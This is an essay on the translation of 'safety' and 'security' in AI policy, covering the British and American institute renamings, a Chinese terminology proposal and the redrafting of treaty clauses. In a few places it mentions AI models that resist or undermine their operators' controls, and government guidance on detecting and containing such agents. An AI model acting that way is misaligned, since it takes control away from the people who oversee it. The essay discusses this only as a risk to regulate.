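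The speech also discusses loss of control, which the press release does not mention. Kyle told the conference that the scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. A foreign journalist who worked only from the release would have missed this risk, which doesn't involve a human attacker.

### What the United States changed

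On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources for a planned name that still included "safety". Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word. If the sources were right, American officials had been willing to keep it until shortly before the announcement.

Lutnick's reasons were mainly about regulation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would remain secure by U.S. national security standards. He said the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

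The centre's name doesn't include "security", but the word occurs throughout its list of tasks. "Safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. CAISI was to improve the security of AI systems and test them for risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for back doors in adversaries' systems. A translator who knew only the name might expect a body that writes technical standards.

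The centre has since changed its name again. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, the White House told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now appears on its web page as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The letters "AI" in the new abbreviation stand for "Advancing Innovation", so a translator who expands them as "artificial intelligence" will get the name wrong.

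### Where the British change disappears

The table gives literal translations of the two British names. Journalists may choose other words or keep the English.

| Language | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Can the reader see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 人工智能安全研究所 | 人工智能安全研究所 | No |
| German | KI-Sicherheitsinstitut | KI-Sicherheitsinstitut | No |
| French | Institut de la sécurité de l'IA | Institut de la sécurité de l'IA | No, unless the translator uses sûreté for one of them |
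| Spanish | Instituto de Seguridad de la IA | Instituto de Seguridad de la IA | No |
| Japanese | AIセーフティ研究所 | AIセキュリティ研究所 | Yes, through two loanwords |
| Korean | AI안전연구소 | AI보안연구소 or AI안보연구소 | Yes, but the translator has to choose a kind of security |

Zhao, the computer scientist who wants a separate Chinese word for security, opens his article with the British renaming. He gives the name of the 2023 summit in Chinese, with the English in brackets, but leaves both names of the institute in English. In Chinese, both would be 人工智能安全研究所. He then explains, in Chinese, that the new name emphasises national security and criminal misuse.

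Zhao presents the renaming as a vivid example of how the two words are used differently to classify risks and assign work. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the government insisted that the work would stay the same under either word. His glossary also defines AI security mainly as the ability of models, data and systems to withstand threats and abuse, which leaves out much of what the institute studies.

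German writers can avoid the problem by keeping the English term, as Bitkom and the TÜV-Verband did when they called Germany's planned institute an "AI Security Institute". Although they used the same term, the two associations expected different things from the institute.

The change from "safety" to "security" is clear in Korean, but "security" is hard to translate. *Boan* suggests computer or site security, and *anbo* suggests the security of the state. Kyle's reasons for the change included both hacking and national security, but neither word naturally covers fraud or child sexual abuse. Using *boan* would also give the British institute the same Korean name as the one Korea University opened in April 2026. The Japanese loanword *sekyuriti* has a similar drawback because people mostly use it for computers.

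The American change can also disappear when translators render text other than the centre's name. In May 2026, *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA*, an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reported that CAISI would test models before release and improve "la seguridad de la IA". The English was almost certainly "AI security", given the wording of the centre's tasks. But the Spanish phrase is also the ordinary translation of "AI safety", so readers could not tell from it that the American government had stopped using that term.

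### Is English one of few languages with two words?

On the day of Kyle's speech, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, claimed in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that English is "one of the few languages that differentiates between safety and security". Its contrasting example was Chinese, in which anquan does cover both. German and Spanish also use one word for both.

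Korean is a clear counterexample, with anjeon for safety and two everyday words for kinds of security. Dutch has veiligheid and beveiliging. French is a different sort of counterexample. The group's examples of "safety" include aviation and nuclear engineering, where the French terms are sécurité aérienne and sûreté nucléaire. French specialists in both industries distinguish accidents from attacks, but they use sécurité and sûreté in opposite ways.

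These few languages are enough to show that the claim is too sweeping, but not how many of the world's thousands of languages have separate words for safety and security. They also show that having two words does not guarantee that readers will notice a change of name. French AI officials use sécurité for both ideas, so a French reader may learn no more from the new British name than a Chinese reader does.

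### What the British renaming meant

Much of the disagreement over what the renaming meant took place among people writing in English, so translation can't explain it. The Center for AI Policy thought the change dangerously narrowed the institute's work, so that it would deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator" and would neglect systems that malfunction in power grids, water management or financial markets. It compared this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane.

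Kyle's remarks about human control contradict the strongest version of this reading. He also wrote in his letter that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. The group had a stronger case about ordinary unreliability, such as a model misreading a sensor. Kyle mentioned models that resist their operators among the institute's subjects, but not this kind of failure. He assigned the safe adoption of AI across the economy to his department's work on assurance.

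The Center for AI Policy, an English-speaking organisation, took the new remit to be narrower than Kyle described it. It may have done so because it associated the word "security" with adversaries. But the examples in the press release, which all involve a criminal or a hostile state, explain the possible misreading equally well.

The evidence of a misreading is slightly better for TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The article lists fraud and chemical weapons among the risks, yet describes the new name as a definite shift towards cybersecurity. Hacking was not the main subject of the government's announcement, and the new team was for crime. Technology journalists commonly use "security" to mean protection against hackers, so a misreading of the word is probable and is the best available explanation. The article could still be loose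 writing by someone who understood the announcement.

Another view is that the government relabelled similar work. Kyle and Hogarth had an interest in saying so, since they needed to keep the institute's scientists and its agreements with companies. But an outsider, Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne, also told Axios that some "safety-related work" appeared to be continuing, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material. The government had described this work as security when it announced a new team for it.

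The new team and the defence partnership are the best evidence for a sharper focus on crime and state threats. The institute was to continue testing models to find dangers before anyone exploited them, so a headline in GovInsider, a Singapore publication, oversimplified the change when it described a move from a preventive to a defensive stance. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is preventive even when the purpose is national defence.

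The AI Security Institute's later statements do not limit its work to threats from attackers. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and the UK government still describes its mission as covering the risks of advanced AI in general. The institute's paper *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* connects trust in AI with understanding "why AI systems behave as they do", which matters for malfunctions as much as for misuse. Neither the mission description nor the paper mentions bias. Both are too general to show how the institute divides its staff and money, and comparing its research projects before and after February 2025 would be a much better test.

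The institute most likely kept its core work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, took on more work on crime, and excluded bias, which it may never have studied much. This account combines parts of all three readings.

### The American centre's later work

American observers disagreed similarly about their own institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, included a comment welcoming the continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

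A presentation from NIST (2026) supports Carvao's point about priorities. None of CAISI's five focus areas in March 2026 was specifically about harm to the public. They were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

Some of the centre's work nevertheless looks like AI safety under another name. Since the order on super intelligence, it has issued guidance with two security agencies on incidents during the training and testing of models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance covers cases in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. It advises developers to detect the behaviour, shut it down and confirm that it is contained before the agents resume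 work. Lin and colleagues would class such an agent as a safety problem, but the agencies based the guidance on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents.

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which dropped "Safety" from its name at the end of May 2026. The National (2026), a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, began its report by noting the missing word and quoted NIST's explanation that the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of the six task groups would deal with bias and the limitations of generative tools. A foreign official could not have predicted from the names that the Americans would keep some work on bias after removing "safety", or that the British would rule out a focus on bias when they adopted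 "security".

### The international network

After Britain renamed its institute, Japan's and Korea's kept their names, and Germany's new one has both "Security" and "Safety" in its title. All of them were affected by the change to the international network, which ten members launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so its name had never fitted every member exactly.

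In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It did not present the change as a response to the British and American renamings, but they may have contributed, since two founding members no longer had "safety" in their names and a title based on "security" would have suited Japan and Korea no better.

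The network's new name is long, but translators should find it easier than the old one. "Measurement", "evaluation" and "science" have ordinary equivalents in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Korean. Because these words describe the members' shared work rather than what they are trying to prevent, translators don't have to decide whether the danger comes from an accident or an attacker.

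## Choosing wording that keeps the two meanings apart

The international network could drop "safety" because its new name only has to describe its members' work. But people who write laws, contracts or engineering reports usually have to tell someone what to protect against. They can add the source word in brackets, borrow it, introduce a native term, define the word they already have, or name the danger instead.

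Zhu (2025), a Chinese expert, faced a similar choice when translating "nuclear failsafe", which means measures against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. In *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”*, Zhu wanted a Chinese term that could help US–China talks move from experts to officials. Zhu puts accuracy first, then a single clear meaning, readability, and how easily a reader can work back to the original word. Zhu also considers established usage. The table applies a shorter version of this test to "safety" and "security". The ratings are judgements based on the cases below the table.

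| Remedy | Accuracy | Readability | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source word in brackets | Only as good as the source word | Good once, tiresome if repeated | High in papers and reports, low in laws |
| Loanword | Good among people who share a definition | Poor for outsiders | High in Japanese and German, low in Chinese |
| New native term | Good once readers have learned it | Awkward at first | Uncertain, and slow |
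| Definitions clause | Good for people who read it | Leaves the main text short | High in laws and standards |
| Naming the danger | Best for the dangers it covers | Plain but long | Good for duties, poor for names |

### How the remedies work in practice

The simplest remedy is to add the English in brackets. Multitran, an online dictionary, translates "Microsoft Safety and Security Center" as "Microsoft 安全中心" ("Microsoft anquan centre"), using the single word anquan for both nouns. With the English in brackets, a Chinese reader could see that the original name has two. But the English word may itself be confusing. In *Ru he fan yi wang luo an quan*, a blog post on how to translate wangluo anquan, joeythetranslator points out that the Biden administration created a "Cyber Safety Review Board" although "Cybersecurity" would have fitted the US cybersecurity agency's own explanation better.

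Languages differ in how readily they borrow words. Japanese borrows the English word "security" in kaku sekyuriti (核セキュリティ), the term for nuclear security in a list on the website Hiroshima for Peace. German engineers use the English words "safety" and "security". Chinese writers prefer to translate the meaning and borrow the sound only when they have to. Zhu notes that this convention agrees with a theory of transliteration by Xuanzang, a Buddhist scholar of the Tang dynasty.

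To keep the two meanings apart, a language can use a separate native word or add a qualifier to the existing one. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain used both methods in the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which China coordinated. In Russian, nuclear safety is yadernaya bezopasnost, and nuclear security is the same phrase with the word for "physical" in front. In Chinese, nuclear safety is he anquan (核安全) and nuclear security is he anbao (核安保).

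Such pairs don't prevent every mistake. In the French text of the same glossary, the working group places an IAEA "Specific Safety Guide" on spent fuel in the "Collection Sécurité nucléaire", which is the name of the agency's security series. The English version of an article by Surchina, a Russian diplomat, describes nuclear safety as the protection of nuclear materials and facilities, and nuclear security as the protection of power plants. Neither description fits the IAEA's definitions, and a translator may have swapped the two terms.

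Official approval does not guarantee that people will use a term. China's national terminology committee approved guzhang anquan (故障安全, literally "fault safety") for "failsafe" in 2003. More than 20 years later, Zhu found it debatable whether the nuclear version was in common use and discussed 17 candidate translations.

A definitions clause avoids new words, but readers need to see it alongside the text. The English *Glossary* to an article from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur defines "safety", except in "nuclear safety", as protection against terrorism and other malicious acts. The entry's heading includes sûreté, so the translator probably chose "safety" for that word throughout. The definition lets readers follow the article, but someone who sees a sentence quoted without it will probably think of accidents.

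In Guide 51, ISO/IEC advise drafters to replace "safe" and "safety" with the objective wherever possible, for example "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering", because people may take "safe" as a promise of no risk. The advice also helps translators, because "slip resistant" names the danger and cannot be mistaken for a reference to security. It would be particularly useful in French, where sécurité translates "safety" in the guide's title and "security" in ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021).

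The linguistics paper *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) similarly compares the three terms by paraphrasing them in simple words that translate easily between languages. But a legal duty written in plain words can leave out a danger that its drafters didn't foresee, and a list of dangers is too long for an institute's name.

### Zhao's proposal

In May 2026, Zhao proposed that writers in Chinese computer science and engineering keep anquan for safety and use the native term anbao (安保) for security in new papers, textbooks, glossaries and project documents. Adding -xing (性) turns either word into the name of a property of a system, so a car can have both anquanxing and anbaoxing.

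Zhao uses a new word for "security" and keeps *anquan* for "safety", because standards already use *gongneng anquan* for "functional safety". The change matters most in phrases that contain both ideas.

| English | With one word for both | Zhao's version |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | 人工智能安全 (AI anquan) | 人工智能安保 (AI anbao) |
| cybersecurity | 网络安全 (network anquan) | 网络安保 (network anbao) |
| safety-security co-assurance | 安全-安全协同保证 (anquan-anquan co-assurance) | 安全-安保协同保障 (anquan-anbao co-assurance) |
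| security-informed safety | 安全知悉的安全 (anquan-aware anquan) | 安保知情安全 (anbao-informed anquan) |

Under Zhao's proposal, laws, standards and institutions would keep their official names. An author who cites a standard on wangluo anquan would copy its title exactly, then explain at first use that their own article calls the field wangluo anbao. Zhao also wants authors to give the English term in brackets at first use and to avoid using anquan alone to mean security in titles, abstracts and keywords. He does not seek to change popular usage. To help the term spread, he suggests using it in course outlines, dataset labels and peer reviews, and citing his article instead of repeating the argument.

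Zhao prefers anbao to several alternatives because it already suggests guarding against threats, combines easily with other nouns, and is close enough to anquan for readers to guess its meaning. Anfang (安防) sounds natural in "network anfang", but people associate it with burglar alarms, cameras and door controls, which makes it too narrow for cryptography or protecting a model's weights. Baomixing (保密性) means confidentiality, so it leaves out tampering and loss of service. Anquan fanghu (安全防护, "anquan protection") explains the idea but is too clumsy to build other terms from.

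Zhao's precedents are diplomatic, such as a China–Peru mechanism for protecting Chinese people and projects. Nuclear security is a better precedent, although he doesn't mention it. The P5 Working Group uses *he anbao* and cites the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series by a Chinese name that contains the term. Chinese nuclear specialists therefore already make the distinction Zhao wants, in a field where confusing accidents with theft would be serious.

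The nuclear example also suggests that anbao is unlikely to replace anquan everywhere. The same glossary keeps anquan in "security assurances", which are promises to states about nuclear attack. Xi Jinping's 2014 speech at the Nuclear Security Summit, quoted in *“核安全”英语怎么说?*, a lesson for Chinese learners of English, refers to the summit as he anquan. The English version of one short passage translates anquan as "safety", "security" and part of "safeguards". A translator who adopted anbao for engineering would still need anquan for national security, and would have to choose between them for a name like "AI Security Institute".

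### Three objections to anbao

Zhao considers fixed usage the strongest objection to his proposal, because anquan is already in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. He replies that writers can start with new documents, and that fixed usage makes change more urgent, because explaining an ambiguous word in conversation no longer solves the problem once the word is in a requirements template or database field. This is a good argument for trying anbao in a new template, but it is less convincing for existing fields, where readers would have to learn that wangluo anquan and wangluo anbao are the same subject and search for both.

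According to joeythetranslator, China's Cybersecurity Law defines wangluo anquan ("network anquan") as preventing attacks, intrusions and illegal use, as well as incidents, which it lists separately. Chinese regulators also apply the term to online content. If anbao means protection against threats and abuse, an engineer who changed "network anquan" to "network anbao" could unintentionally drop accidents from the scope.

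Zhao answers the objection that anbao doesn't sound like a computing term by arguing that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from elsewhere. He adds that its association with public protection is useful now that attacks on software can stop cars and factories. Nuclear specialists seem to manage with the word, which supports him. But firewalls were new and needed a name, whereas Chinese engineers have talked about security for decades without anbao. The unfamiliar sound probably wouldn't stop a specialist who needed the distinction from using the word, but it gives everyone else a reason not to adopt it.

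The last objection is that safety and security overlap too much to separate. Zhao replies that doctors deal with causes, symptoms and treatments together but still distinguish between them. Engineers who say "if it is not secure, it is not safe" mean that an attack can invalidate a safety argument, and the sentence only makes sense in Chinese if "secure" and "safe" are translated with different words. He cites Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who recommend keeping safety and security reviews fairly independent and exchanging information between them at set points.

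This is his best reply, though a second word does not settle borderline cases. A model that evades its own operators behaves like an adversary, even though there is no outside attacker. Chinese engineers would have to argue about whether to call this a safety or a security problem, as English-speaking engineers already do.

No other author appears to have published a response to Zhao's proposal or adopted his terms, which is unsurprising so soon after publication. Including both terms in a standards committee's glossary would do more to spread the use of anbao than another article arguing for it.

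### The case for a broad word

Negotiators sometimes want a word with more than one meaning. *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, from CIE's educational site on Israel, describes how parties adopt wording so ambiguous that both can accept it without changing their positions. A promise to cooperate on AI anquan could work this way. China could take the term to include threats to political stability, the United States could take it to include models that escape control, and both could start with the risks they share.

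Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation in International Relations* quotes Rockwood, who worked on the IAEA's 2003 reports about Iran. Member states disagreed about the consequences of the word "noncompliance", so the agency wrote instead that Iran had "failed to meet its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". This wording still described what Iran had done but left out the disputed label. A drafter does the same by naming a danger instead of arguing about "safety".

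Real vagueness is riskier. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* blames it for prolonging and finally dooming the Oslo process between Israel and the Palestinians. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* is more favourable, but only when the parties agree to be ambiguous. Translated texts often don't meet that condition. If the Chinese text has anquan and the English has "safety", the Chinese side may see a promise that covers hacking and the English-speaking side may not, even though neither agreed to leave the question open. These sources discuss nuclear inspections and conflicts between states, so their lessons apply to AI only by analogy.

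Engineers have a different reason to treat safety and security together, because the same event can involve both. Clements and StJohn-Green write in *Safety Versus Security* that nuclear plants increasingly need computer security to support safety, and safety analysis to inform computer security. In China, *From perfect secrecy to perfect safety & security* (2023), from a military university and a network research laboratory, presents the two as one goal in its title.

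However, people can work on safety and security together without using one word for both. Clements and StJohn-Green warn that the nuclear industry's "Safety-First" culture can hide the differences between the two. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) advises designers of critical infrastructure to resolve the ambiguity early, to save time and leave fewer risks uncovered. A broad term makes most sense when nobody knows the cause of an incident yet, as may happen with calls on the US–China incident channel. Even then, a rule can avoid both words. For example, a power company's duty to report "any unplanned shutdown, whatever its cause" would cover both faults and attacks.

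### Redrafting a promise of "safe and secure AI"

The clause, translations and redraft in this example are invented. Suppose several governments promise: "The parties will ensure safe and secure AI."

| Language | Translation | Back into English | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 各方将确保人工智能安全可靠。 | The parties will ensure that AI is safe or secure, and reliable. | "Secure" has no word of its own, and "reliable" is new |
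| French | Les parties veilleront à ce que l'IA soit sûre et sécurisée. | The parties will see to it that AI is safe and secured. | "Safe" could also mean reliable, and "secured" suggests protection against intruders |
| German | Die Parteien gewährleisten sichere KI. | The parties guarantee safe or secure AI. | Two adjectives have become one |

A German translator could add geschützte (protected) for "secure", and a Chinese one could write anquan and anbao. Either change would restore the number of adjectives. It would not tell anyone what to do, because the English doesn't say who might get hurt, what might cause it, or which company or agency has to act. A better version needs separate duties:

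1. Before releasing a model, the developer must test whether its errors could injure people who rely on it, and correct those that could.
2. The developer must prevent outsiders and employees from copying the model without permission.
3. The developer must test whether the model helps users make biological weapons, and must block such help before release.
4. If the model disobeys its operator, the operator must stop it and inform the regulator, even if the cause is unknown.

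The second duty now survives translation almost unchanged.

| Language | Translation | Back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 开发者必须防止外部人员和员工未经许可复制模型。 | The developer must prevent outside persons and employees from copying the model without permission. |
| French | Le développeur doit empêcher les personnes extérieures et les employés de copier le modèle sans autorisation. | The developer must prevent outside persons and employees from copying the model without authorisation. |
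| German | Der Entwickler muss verhindern, dass Außenstehende und Beschäftigte das Modell ohne Erlaubnis kopieren. | The developer must prevent outsiders and employees from copying the model without permission. |

None of these sentences contains anquan, sûreté, sécurité or Sicherheit, so a nuclear engineer and an aviation regulator would understand the French the same way. The redraft is much longer than the original, though, and it has gaps. The second duty covers theft but not tampering, which "secure" would have included, so the drafter should add "or altering" after "copying". The list also doesn't cover discrimination.

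Governments would also find the new version harder to accept, because they would have to agree on who counts as the developer and which weapons to name. Some might refuse to sign. In that case, they could keep "safe and secure AI" in the preamble as a shared aim and put only the duties they agree on in the body. Translators should then use a broad expression in every language, so that all sides know what they have left open.

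### Checklist

For translators:

- Keep the official names of laws, standards and institutions, and explain the literal meaning if it matters.
- Work out what causes the harm, what needs protection and who must act before choosing a word.
- Look for a definition in the text, and translate it along with the term.
- If the passage covers accidents and attacks, use both words or describe both dangers.
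- If you can't tell which it covers, add the source word in brackets or a note.
- Use the same translation for the same duty throughout.

For reviewers:

- Have someone who hasn't seen the original translate the main duties back.
- Wherever the translation switches between "safety" and "security", check that the original changes too.
- Compare two editions in the original language before reporting a change of policy.
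- Show French text to readers from different industries.
- Before calling something a misreading, identify the reader and rule out other explanations.
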